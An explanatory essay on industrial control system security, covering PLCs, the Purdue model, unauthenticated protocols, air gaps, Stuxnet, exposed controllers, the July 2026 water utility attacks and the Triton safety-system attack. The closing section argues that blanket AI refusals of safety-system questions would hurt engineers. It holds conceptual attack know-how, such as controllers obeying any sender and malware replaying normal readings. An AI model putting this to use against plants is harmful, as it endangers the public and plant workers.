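# AI assistance with industrial control systems: what the security norms of the sector imply

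## How industrial control systems work and why their security differs

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens, networks and software that run an industrial process, such as treating water, refining oil or generating electricity. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), meaning hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Railway signals and the heating controls of a large building are also OT. OT is usually contrasted with information technology (IT), which handles an office's email, files and databases.

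Early industrial control systems had little in common with office computer systems. They ran on specialised hardware, used their makers' own protocols and had no links to outside networks. Plant owners have since replaced much of that with cheap standard parts, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Ordinary computers, Ethernet and wireless links let head office read production figures as they come in and let engineers investigate faults from home, but they also removed most of the plants' isolation. Control systems now resemble office systems, but office security practices don't transfer to them nearly as well as the technology did, and much of what the sector does differently follows from that.

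Control systems vary a good deal with how widely the equipment is spread. A refinery sits on one site and typically runs on a distributed control system, in which a central supervisory system coordinates many local controllers. A pipeline or a power grid is spread over a region, so its owner uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from remote sites into one control centre and sends commands back. Both kinds rely on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. A single PLC may be enough to control a small plant.

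### A town water works

A water works that serves a few thousand people might pump water from a well, add chlorine to kill germs and send the water into the mains. Its controls would consist of a PLC that doses the chlorine, an operator screen, an independent shutdown, and a remote connection for the contractor who installed them.

The dosing works as a loop. A sensor in the outgoing pipe measures the chlorine and sends the reading to the PLC, which compares it with the set point, the target an operator has chosen. If the water carries too little chlorine, the PLC speeds up the dosing pump, and if it carries too much, the PLC slows the pump down. The new dose then changes the next reading. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the pump would run at a fixed rate. NIST gives cycle times for closed loops ranging from milliseconds to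 minutes, a pace workers could not match by hand. A worker can still set the pump directly in manual mode, which matters a great deal when things go wrong.

The operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), shows the chlorine level, the pump's speed and any alarms, and lets the operator change the set point. The PLC doesn't rely on the screen from minute to minute, so dosing would continue if somebody unplugged the screen.

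The shutdown has its own sensor and wiring. If the chlorine level passes a fixed limit, the shutdown cuts power to the dosing pump, whatever the PLC commands. Refineries and chemical plants have a far more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state.

The town has no control engineer on its payroll, so the contractor that built the system maintains it from an office forty miles away, through a cellular modem in the pump house. The modem saves the contractor a long drive whenever an alarm sounds at night, but an attacker could also use it to get into the system.

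### From the sensor to the office

The standard map of such a plant is the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and takes its name from Purdue University. Stephen Mathezer, in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the training body SANS, sets out its six levels. They fit the water works like this:

| Level | What sits there | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Services for the whole organisation | The town hall's email and personnel servers |
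| 4 | The site's office network | The billing clerk's computer |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The server that stores the plant's readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator screen |
| 1 | Controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Sensors and the devices that act on the process | The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump |

The important border is between levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT. Some plants once had no connection across it, which is called an air gap, though Mathezer thinks the term rarely fits a modern plant. Plants now usually place a buffer network between two sets of firewall rules, so that no office machine connects directly to a plant machine.

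Devices at lower levels have more power over the process and less protection of their own. The billing clerk's computer has antivirus software but can't control the chlorine. The PLC does control it, and relies almost entirely on the layers above to keep intruders out. The contractor's modem is a problem because it connects to the plant near the bottom level, so anyone who comes in through it bypasses every defence the town put at the top.

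At the S4 security conference in 2019, two specialists, Brad Hegrat and Joel Langill, debated whether the model was out of date. Hegrat called it essentially dead because IT and OT had converged. Langill granted that it probably no longer described real networks, but wanted to keep the idea of layers and of a reason for each one. Mathezer's view is closer to Langill's, but Mathezer also points out that the model's designers never meant it as a security scheme. The modem is evidence for both sides. It fits none of the levels in the table, which counts against the model as a description, but the table is needed to see what is wrong with the modem.

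IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial systems, divides plants up more flexibly. An owner groups equipment with similar functions and risks into zones, and treats the communication between two zones as a conduit. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the series, the owner must then assess the risk of each zone and conduit in detail and set target security levels. The PLC and its screen might form one zone, the shutdown system another and the office a third. The modem, which everyone had forgotten about, would become a conduit that the owner has to assess.

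### Losing view and losing control

Loss of view means that operators can no longer see what the process is doing, though the process itself may be running normally. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, reserves the term for a sustained or permanent loss that someone has to fix on site, with a restart or by running the equipment by hand. If the screen at the water works goes blank, the PLC probably keeps dosing correctly, but the operator can't know that and has to send someone to the pipe with a test kit.

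Loss of control is worse, because operators can't issue commands. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines it as continuing even after the interference has stopped. The entry's main example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported by the country's information security office in 2014, that led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace and heavy damage. The two losses often occur together. Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium producer, suffered both when malware spread through some of its production systems, and it switched to manual operation.

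NIST also lists a subtler case, in which operators receive false information. Unlike a blank screen, a false chlorine reading that looks steady and normal gives the operator no sign that something is wrong.

American water utilities suffered both losses in the last week of July 2026, when attackers locked them out of PLCs connected directly to the internet. The FBI and EPA's public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), cites reports from utilities in at least seven states within three days. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026), and nine systems in Michigan also reported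 attacks. Some utilities switched to manual operation or shut down parts of their systems. State officials said the drinking water stayed safe.

The harm to a utility depended partly on what its PLC did and whether staff could still work the equipment by hand. Losing a controller that only monitors a tank is less serious than losing one that runs the pumps. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by third parties. This bears directly on the contractor with the modem, because if a firm wires up twenty towns in the same way, an attacker who gets into one may find it easier to get into the others.

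### Why secrecy comes last

Office security has three classic goals: keeping information from people who shouldn't read it (confidentiality), keeping it correct (integrity), and making sure people can get it when they need it (availability). Confidentiality usually comes first because the worst common outcome is a leak. For operational technology (OT), NIST typically ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three.

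The water works illustrates the reasons. If a stranger learns today's chlorine level, little happens. If the PLC receives the wrong level, it will dose wrongly until the shutdown trips or somebody notices. If the pumps stop, pressure falls across the town. People often shorten this to "availability first", which understates the importance of integrity, because a plant that keeps running on bad data can be more dangerous than one that has stopped.

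Confidentiality still matters. An outsider shouldn't have the plant's passwords or network drawings, and a drug maker's process settings may be worth stealing. But when confidentiality conflicts with the other goals, they take priority.

The ordering changes which protections are acceptable. Many office systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, and nobody is hurt if an accountant has to wait for the help desk. The same rule on an operator screen may shut out the only person on duty during a chlorine alarm. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other federal departments, is meant to help plants adopt an approach that trusts no user or device by default. It still treats emergency access as non-negotiable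 and calls for agreeing the emergency procedure in advance, possibly with special accounts that expire quickly and leave a strict audit trail.

### Old controllers that obey any command

NIST puts the life of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT equipment at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. CISA describes OT lifetimes in decades. Equipment stays in service this long partly because replacing it is expensive, but also because the control system has been tested at length with its particular pumps and pipes, and a replacement means repeating much of that testing. A PLC that has dosed chlorine properly since 2009 also has a safety record that a new one lacks.

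Many older controllers lack the memory or processing power for encryption, event logs or even passwords, and software patches can't fix this. Often only one vendor can service them, and an owner who installs another company's security software without that vendor's approval may lose the support contract.

The most consequential thing these machines inherited is their communication protocols, which engineers designed for reliability when only trusted equipment shared the network. A message to the PLC carries an instruction, such as a new set point, but no proof of who sent it. The PLC can't distinguish the operator's screen from an intruder's laptop, so it carries out instructions from either. CISA wrote in a February 2026 guide, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that many owners still use protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks".

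Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few plants use them. CISA interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including water, to find out why. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes their answers in detail. The first concern was cost, since upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did. Operators also worried about delay. One electrical standard allows certain protective messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old device may need longer than that just to check a signature. Operators also feared that an expired digital certificate, which is used to verify a device's identity, would cause a critical safety message to be dropped.

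Some of the resistance to secure communication arose because many of those interviewed mistakenly thought it meant encrypting everything, which would make their own networks harder to monitor. The operators mostly wanted message signing, which proves where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, without requiring them to hide its contents. Delay is much less of a concern at a water works than in a substation, since a chlorine pump can wait half a second without harm, but cost is at least as much of a concern. In its notice *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, expects the industry to be working around the old protocols for decades.

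Because the controller does not check who is sending it commands, protecting it mostly means limiting who can reach it, which is why network borders get so much attention. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch. NIST, the FBI and the EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program until someone turns the key in person.

### Restarting a machine

Suppose the same vendor issues a security update for the billing clerk's computer and for the PLC, and both need a restart.

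The clerk's computer installs the update overnight. If something breaks, the clerk loses a morning and a technician reinstalls the machine.

The PLC can't simply restart, because nothing adjusts the chlorine while it is down and the town is still using the water. The vendor first has to test the update against its own control software. Then the works should test it again, preferably on a spare controller if it has one. CISA's guide recommends that a review board consider the engineering, the effect on safety systems, the physical limits of the old hardware, the disruption to operations and the later cost of maintenance. The manager then picks a date, days or weeks ahead, when demand is low and the storage tank is full. On the day, the contractor takes a full backup, a worker stands by to run the dosing pump by hand, and the PLC restarts. Before anyone leaves, the contractor checks the program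 and takes a second backup, and the worker compares the sensor's reading with a hand test.

All of that assumes the update works. If it fails, the town could be on manual dosing until a replacement controller arrives, and the vendor may no longer stock a model that old. Given that risk, a manager who waits for the next planned shutdown isn't being careless. But if that shutdown is in the spring, the flaw the update would fix remains through the winter.

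## Isolation from the internet as a security assumption

A manager who waits until spring to fix a known flaw in a controller usually assumes that nobody can reach it before then. Isolation is the main protection for a lot of old equipment. How well it works depends on how the plant is isolated, and people in the sector use the word "isolation" for several quite different arrangements.

### What counts as an air gap

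Strictly, an air gap rules out every connection between a control system and outside networks, including telephone lines, wireless links and temporary cables. To create one at the town water works, the staff would have to remove the contractor's modem and unplug the cable that carries readings to the town hall. The contractor would again have to drive out for every alarm, and the town hall would get its pumping figures on paper.

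A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to rules but leaves the connection in place. It is therefore not an air gap, though people often talk as if it were. If the rules let a contractor's laptop through, they also let through anyone who has taken over that laptop.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter. Its hardware can send data in only one direction, typically because the plant's side has a light transmitter and no receiver. The town hall can see the chlorine level, but nothing it sends can reach the PLC through the gateway. This protects against an attacker on the internet nearly as well as an air gap. It also prevents remote repairs, so somebody may be tempted to add a second connection for the contractor, which would undo the benefit.

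Sometimes everyone at a site believes the network is isolated when it isn't. For example, the drawings show no outside link and the manager says in good faith that there isn't one, but the pump house has a modem that nobody documented. This looks the same as an air gap to the operator, so the only way to find out is to inspect the site.

### Stuxnet

The best-known test of a real air gap is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that the software must therefore have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps one that staff had used in their own infected computers. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that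 contractors unknowingly brought it in on their laptops and drives, since they had legitimate access to the plant but much weaker security. Both accounts are inferences, but they agree that people carried the software across the gap in the course of ordinary work.

Stuxnet got out of Natanz the same way it got in. It eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world, which Langner attributes to contractors who worked at Natanz and then connected the same laptops at their other clients' sites.

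Operators in the control room saw normal readings throughout the Stuxnet attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version, apparently active by late 2007, that hid its activity from them. That version played back recorded data from normal operation. According to Langner, the later version, from 2009, used a simpler method that would have left any display of the centrifuges' speed showing the last normal value, although popular accounts often say that it also played back recorded data.

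How much damage Stuxnet did is still disputed. Albright and colleagues began with the quarterly reports of international nuclear inspectors. Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. This type of centrifuge broke often, and officials close to the inspectors estimated ordinary losses at up to ten percent a year. So the plant seems to have lost about a normal year's worth of machines within a few months. That is suspicious, but a badly made batch could also explain it, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

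The security company Symantec had meanwhile analyzed the code and, in a dossier that Albright and colleagues drew on, identified two sequences capable of destroying centrifuges. Langner had no doubt about the target but still called the actual outcome unclear, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers the software had infected. He thought its creators wanted centrifuges to wear out early and engineers to lose faith in their own plant, and never wanted mass destruction. The early wear would look much like chance failures in the inspectors' figures.

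Whether the software reached Iran's nuclear sites matters more to the question of isolation than how many centrifuges it broke, and even Iranian officials largely conceded that it did. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that a virus had reached the sites, but insisted that staff had caught it before it did harm. The president said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. After Stuxnet became public, many people recommended air gaps as a defence against the next such attack, which Langner took as a sign that they had not understood Stuxnet.

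### Counting the controllers anyone can reach

Few plants will ever face an attacker that determined. A plant is more likely to be exposed because it was never isolated from the internet in the first place. Several groups regularly scan the internet and count the addresses that respond as industrial equipment would. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) provides the academic count. Two companies publish larger counts, Censys in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) and the security-ratings firm Bitsight in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026).

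| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | Devices using 15 common industrial protocols | 68,243 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Computers and devices running industrial services or tools | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, by month | Internet addresses answering in 15 industrial protocols | About 180,000 |

The highest figure is more than two and a half times the lowest, mostly because the three count different things. They cover different protocols, and a controller on a mobile network may be counted several times in a month because its address changes often. Some of the controllers counted are decoys that researchers and defenders set up to study attackers. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on such decoys, cites a census of about 150,000 exposed systems in which roughly one in five was a decoy or otherwise anomalous. Reducing the Censys figure by a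 fifth would still leave more than 100,000.

Not all of these systems run anything vital, since the protocols are also common in heating and lighting controls. The counts also don't show what share of the world's controllers is exposed, because nobody knows how many controllers there are. Umbelino had to compare countries by their industrial energy use because there was no better measure. The figures therefore can't support a claim that most plants are reachable from the internet, but they do show that a great many still are after years of official warnings.

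The trend is roughly flat. Censys found about 4% more exposed hosts than in 2024, while Bitsight's monthly count stopped growing during 2025. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four kinds of equipment that Iranian hackers had previously targeted or shown interest in. Exposure of all four fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 30.9% in one case but only 2.8% in another.

Warning the owners is hard because about 70% of the hosts that Censys counted are on consumer or mobile networks, where the public registration names the telephone company rather than the plant. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller can write to the telephone company, but it has no authority over the pump, and the utility may never hear about the problem.

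### The water utilities in July 2026

The July attacks on American water utilities showed what this exposure can lead to. Within days of the first federal notice, the number of affected states rose from seven to at least 12, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. CISA later said it knew of more than 100 targeted systems, all exposed to the internet. Attackers usually got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, the same arrangement as in the town's pump house, according to the CISA statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026).

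Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some operated their systems manually for an extended period. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, gives two examples. In Braham, Minnesota, the attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant. In Plymouth, cellular communications failed at two water towers and several of the stations that pump wastewater uphill.

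Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. In April, the EPA (2026) and other agencies had already attributed similar disruption at water systems to Iranian-affiliated attackers. In November, the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on an Iran-linked group that had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with controllers, including those of US water utilities. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group needed no undiscovered flaw to get in because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

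In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) said the attackers were targeting utilities of every size. It told even those with mature security to check their outside connections, because an operator, vendor or installer may have fitted a modem that appears in no record and that routine scans miss. A federal advisory on Siemens controllers in August acknowledged that most users of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure, because a third-party vendor introduced it, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). A plant manager's sincere statement that the plant is isolated is therefore weak evidence that it is.

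### "The plant is isolated, so the flaw is harmless"

People who want to publish or explain a flaw in a controller sometimes argue that it can't hurt anyone because the equipment isn't online. Someone asking an AI system about a flaw may offer the same reassurance. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The plant has no network connection to the outside.
2. An attacker can't reach a controller that has no such connection.
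3. A flaw can only do harm if an attacker can reach the controller that has it.
4. Therefore information about the flaw is harmless.

Isolation is worth having because an attacker has to reach a flaw to exploit it. It does not put a controller beyond everyone's reach, since Stuxnet reached disconnected controllers. Few attackers could do what Stuxnet's creators did, so it is fair to say that almost nobody can reach a disconnected controller. But that only shows that its flaws are harmless to nearly everyone, and a plant with a serious enemy could still be at risk.

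The weakest premise is that the plant has no outside connection. Often it is untrue and the speaker doesn't know. Even if it is true, and the engineer has walked the site, opened every cabinet and found no modem, information about a flaw can still do harm elsewhere, because the same model of PLC may be running in hundreds of other places. The plant's isolation would make the information harmless only if every one of those places were isolated too, and given the exposure counts, nobody can say that about a widely sold controller.

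Information about a control system's flaws isn't necessarily dangerous to share just because the system may be reachable from the internet. Plant owners can't fix flaws they haven't heard of, and secrecy about flaws does little to protect a controller that accepts commands from anyone who connects. According to Langner's analysis, even Stuxnet, once it had reached the controllers, relied on legitimate product features rather than unknown flaws. Isolation from the internet isn't enough to show that a piece of information is safe to share. Showing that requires looking at what the information adds for an attacker and who needs it for defence.

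### What isolation still does

A defender of isolation could accept all of this and reply that most attackers are not like the ones who targeted Natanz. The Virginia Fusion Center, a state office that shares threat intelligence, describes opportunists who abuse exposed equipment at scale and choose targets loosely, based on the news or newly published hacking guides. Taking a controller off the internet removes it from their potential targets.

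The two cases in this section support that reply. According to Langner, Stuxnet's creators needed a state's resources for intelligence, infiltration and testing, and testing probably required a working copy of the enrichment equipment. The systems hit in July were already on the internet. Langner had predicted in 2013 that imitators would give up sophistication for scale and target civilian infrastructure that was plentiful and easy to reach.

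In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), Patrick Miller makes a practical case for taking control systems off the internet. CISA had warned on 30 November that attackers were using automated AI tools, which in its view change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. The usual response to faster attackers is to patch faster. A plant that can only restart its controllers at a planned shutdown can't do that, but it can take them off the internet. Miller calls exposure the one timeline an owner controls, and recommends putting control systems behind a single managed entry point.

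CISA told the water utilities to do roughly the same. It let them keep remote access, which many small utilities couldn't manage without, but asked them to route it through a gateway and admit only known machines. This falls short of an air gap, but it would have kept the controllers from being openly visible on the internet in July.

Rodda and Mavroudis call isolation a walled garden and consider it pragmatic, because securing the old devices themselves may cost too much. But it is a single point of failure, because the equipment behind it has no defences against an attacker who gets through. An owner who relies on isolation still needs clean backups and staff who can run the pumps by hand.

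### Connecting a cloud AI service

A plant that connects its control system to a cloud AI service no longer has an air gap, because the service runs on its provider's computers. How much protection the plant loses depends mainly on which way the data can travel.

Suppose the water works sends its chlorine readings to an AI service through a one-way gateway, and the service's advice appears on a screen in the town hall. The town has given up some confidentiality, but nobody can use that link to send the PLC a command. Bad advice can still affect the dosing pump if an operator acts on it, so the defence also depends on the operator's judgement.

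Letting the service change the set point directly is a much bigger step, because it requires a path into the plant. An attacker might then get in through the provider, or through the town's account with it. The contractor's modem posed the same kind of problem, but now the town also depends on the security of a company that may have no experience with water works.

A plant can use AI and keep its air gap. A worker can type a reading into a chatbot on a phone without changing the plant's network. A model can also run on a computer inside the plant, but someone then has to carry in updates on a drive, which could bring in malware, as contractors' drives did at Natanz.

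The connection may also exist without anyone having decided on it. Umbelino points out that some newer controllers can send data straight to cloud platforms, and an installer might turn this on for convenience. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found more than 294,000 addresses associated with AI services on the open internet in early 2026, up from 183,000 the previous October. Probably very few of those are connected with a plant, but an owner who adds an AI service should list its connection alongside the modems and check who can reach it from outside.

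## Safety systems as a protected layer

If an intruder breaks into a plant's network and starts sending commands to its controllers, whether anyone gets hurt depends largely on safety systems that work separately from those controllers. Engineers installed these systems long before they worried about hackers, because sensors drift, valves stick and operators make mistakes.

### Layers of protection

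A refinery vessel could burst if the pressure inside rose too high. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure near its set point by adjusting a valve. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to deal with it. If the operator can't, the safety instrumented system shuts off the feed, using its own sensor, controller and valve. If that fails too, there is a relief valve, which a spring holds closed until the pressure is high enough to push it open. The relief valve contains no software, so it can't be hacked.

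*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) also lists dikes that contain a spill and the siting of dangerous processes far from people as layers of protection. At the town water works, a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose would add a physical layer behind the independent shutdown.

Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown system use the same pressure sensor and it sticks, neither will respond to a rise in pressure, even though the plant's drawings show them as two layers.

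Engineers grade each safety function, such as "shut off the feed above this pressure", by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that the plant rarely needs, the level sets a range for the probability that it fails when called on. A SIL 1 function fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. The level a plant achieves depends on the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a valve that sticks can keep a function below SIL 3 even if it uses what people often call a "SIL 3 controller".

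Suppose that once in ten years neither the controller nor the operator keeps the pressure in the vessel under control. A SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 will fail to stop one such event in 200, so the expected rate of failures is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years. If the relief valve fails one time in 100, the vessel should burst about once in 200,000 years.

That figure assumes that the failures are accidental and unrelated. An intruder who disables the safety function raises its failure probability from 0.005 to 1. If the same intruder also controls the ordinary controller, they can cause the dangerous pressure at any time, so the ten-year interval no longer applies. The only remaining protection is the relief valve, which has a one in 100 chance of failing each time. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that mechanical devices limit the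 damage, so an attacker who compromises the safety controllers has not necessarily compromised safety. That holds for hazards with a mechanical backstop, but a relief valve does not protect against a toxic leak from a cracked pipe.

### The Saudi refinery in 2017

The first publicly known attack on a safety instrumented system took place at a Saudi refinery and petrochemical plant in 2017. Researchers named the malware Triton after its target, Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, though some accounts call it Trisis or HatMan. E&E News identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) uses the same name. But Jeffries and colleagues wrote that nobody had confidently identified the company.

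The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. In early June they accidentally tripped one safety controller, which halted the refinery for seven days. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. The engineers concluded that the fault was mechanical and restarted the plant, which gave the intruders two more months.

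On the evening of 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again, although control room staff had seen nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers that tripped, whereas E&E News reports that two shutdown systems acted and at least six controllers were infected.

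This time the engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of the company, found the Triton files. At first nobody could rule out an insider. The plant was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but the attack caused no physical damage. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to E&E News' sources, said that at worst it could have released toxic hydrogen sulfide and caused explosions.

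The FBI reports that after the plant found the intruders, they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

### The vendor's response

In December 2017 Schneider Electric told its customers about an attack on one customer's safety system, in a notice quoted by Security Affairs. SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* later reported that the malware had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers. The industrial security company Dragos had wrongly written in December, in *TRISIS Malware* (2017), that the malware used no inherent flaw in Schneider's products.

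The attack also depended on the position of a physical key switch, which these controllers have, like many PLCs. The malware could only install itself on a controller whose switch was in the "program" position. In a January 2018 bulletin quoted in *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware* (Ferguson, 2018), Schneider concluded that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed the company's existing advice on the key. Schneider has an interest in pointing this out, but E&E News also reported that the intruders could only overwrite controllers left in program mode.

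Schneider promised a tool to detect and remove the malware and released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

At a press briefing in February 2018, company executives stressed that the safety system had done its job by shutting the plant down, according to Automation World. The controllers did bring the plant to a safe state, but the intruders' poor programming triggered the shutdown. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed the safety system. An earlier safe shutdown, in June 2017, had not led anyone to the intruders.

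Schneider Electric was open about the Triton attack once it understood what had happened. Its cybersecurity director, Andrew Kling, told ITPro Today that the company knew a level of transparency would be required (*Schneider Exec on Why Triton Malware Still Matters*). The company's *One Year After Triton* (2018) said the threat applied to every safety system, whoever made it. The FBI later agreed that someone could design a similar attack against other makers' systems, which supports a claim that could otherwise sound like a vendor spreading the blame.

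### Who was responsible and what they wanted

The first suspect was a group linked to Iran that had also probed the company's networks. In October 2018, however, the security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant had worked on the incident, published *TRITON Attribution* (2018). FireEye expressed high confidence that a Russian state laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, had supported the intrusion. Its evidence included an internet address registered to the institute, which had been used both in the activity and to follow news coverage of Triton. FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute wrote Triton itself, so Jeffries and colleagues are wrong to report that FireEye was highly confident the institute developed it.

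The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, saying it was connected to Triton, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. The sanctions froze any property it had under US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with it, according to Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020).

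In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed a June 2021 grand jury indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, lists charges including conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried and failed to break into a US refinery company in 2018. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

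The evidence about what Triton could do is much stronger than the evidence about what its users planned. By the FBI's account, it gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have kept it from acting in an emergency. Their intent to cause physical harm is an inference. In December 2017, Mandiant judged with only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause damage and had shut the plant down by mistake (The Washington Times, 2017). Mandiant reasoned that the attacker could already have shut the plant down but went on to the safety system anyway, according to *TRITON Attack Targeted Critical Infrastructure, Security Firm Says* (Lemos, 2017). Dragos argued that anyone who targets a safety system must either intend serious damage and deaths or find them acceptable (SiliconANGLE, 2018).

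Mandiant's inference is a good one, because a spy or an extortionist has little use for a disabled safety system. But it doesn't establish that the group had decided to cause an accident at this plant. E&E News' sources thought the intruders wanted lasting access that they could use when they chose, and some observers wondered whether the refinery was a convenient place to practise for other targets. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department describes any attempt to push the process into a dangerous state, which a deadly attack would also have needed. The intruders had built most of the means to cause a disaster and were willing to test them on a working refinery, but it isn't known whether they would have gone on to cause one.

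### Keeping the safety system separate

Engineers already had a rule that a safety system should be independent of the rest of the plant, and that people should change it only on site, under a formal procedure. Most of what went wrong at the refinery broke that rule.

The FBI recommends that safety systems be on isolated networks and that the workstations used to program them never connect to any other network. Controllers should be in locked cabinets, and any other application that needs the safety system's data should get it through a one-way gateway. The plant should control changes to the key's position as it controls changes to the program, and should audit the keys themselves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises removing the key and securing it, and both agencies recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode.

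The key switch is an inexpensive protection against a remote attacker, but it is inconvenient. An engineer who expects to make another change tomorrow may leave it in the program position to avoid walking back to the controller, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

A proper change to a safety system takes several steps. To raise the pressure at which the feed shuts off, an engineer writes down the reason, and a second person checks how the new limit affects the hazard calculation. After a manager approves the change, the engineer tests the new program away from the live plant. The engineer then goes to the cabinet, turns the key, loads the program and checks that the function still trips. Finally, the engineer turns the key back, removes it and records the change. If the program later differs from the record, the plant's staff have reason to suspect an intruder.

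### What this implies for AI help

An AI developer could conclude from this that its models should refuse any question about safety instrumented systems. The case for refusing is stronger than one might expect. The safety system may be the last thing that stops an accident. The attackers at the Saudi refinery were discovered because of mistakes in their code, which AI systems are good at finding. If a refusal kept one such group from fixing its software, that could justify inconveniencing many engineers.

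The norm governs who may change a safety system and how, but it leaves people free to study and discuss safety systems. Most questions engineers might ask an AI system involve no change. They might ask whether a function meets SIL 2, how to write its yearly test, or what could explain a shutdown when every reading was normal. Specialists got that last question wrong in June 2017. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the plant could have understood the attack in less than ten days if staff had noticed the earlier signs. It is unknown whether an AI system would have spotted them, but one that refuses to discuss unexplained trips won't help staff do so. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they deal with system faults, and a blanket refusal would work against that.

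Engineers at small plants would probably lose more from a refusal than those at large ones. A large refinery has specialists and a support contract, and Schneider's staff arrived quickly in June. A small chemical plant may have only one person who looks after the safety system, along with other duties.

Maintenance engineers' ordinary work doesn't require software that secretly alters a safety controller or hides a change from the operators. A model can refuse to write such software and still explain how to calculate a failure probability.

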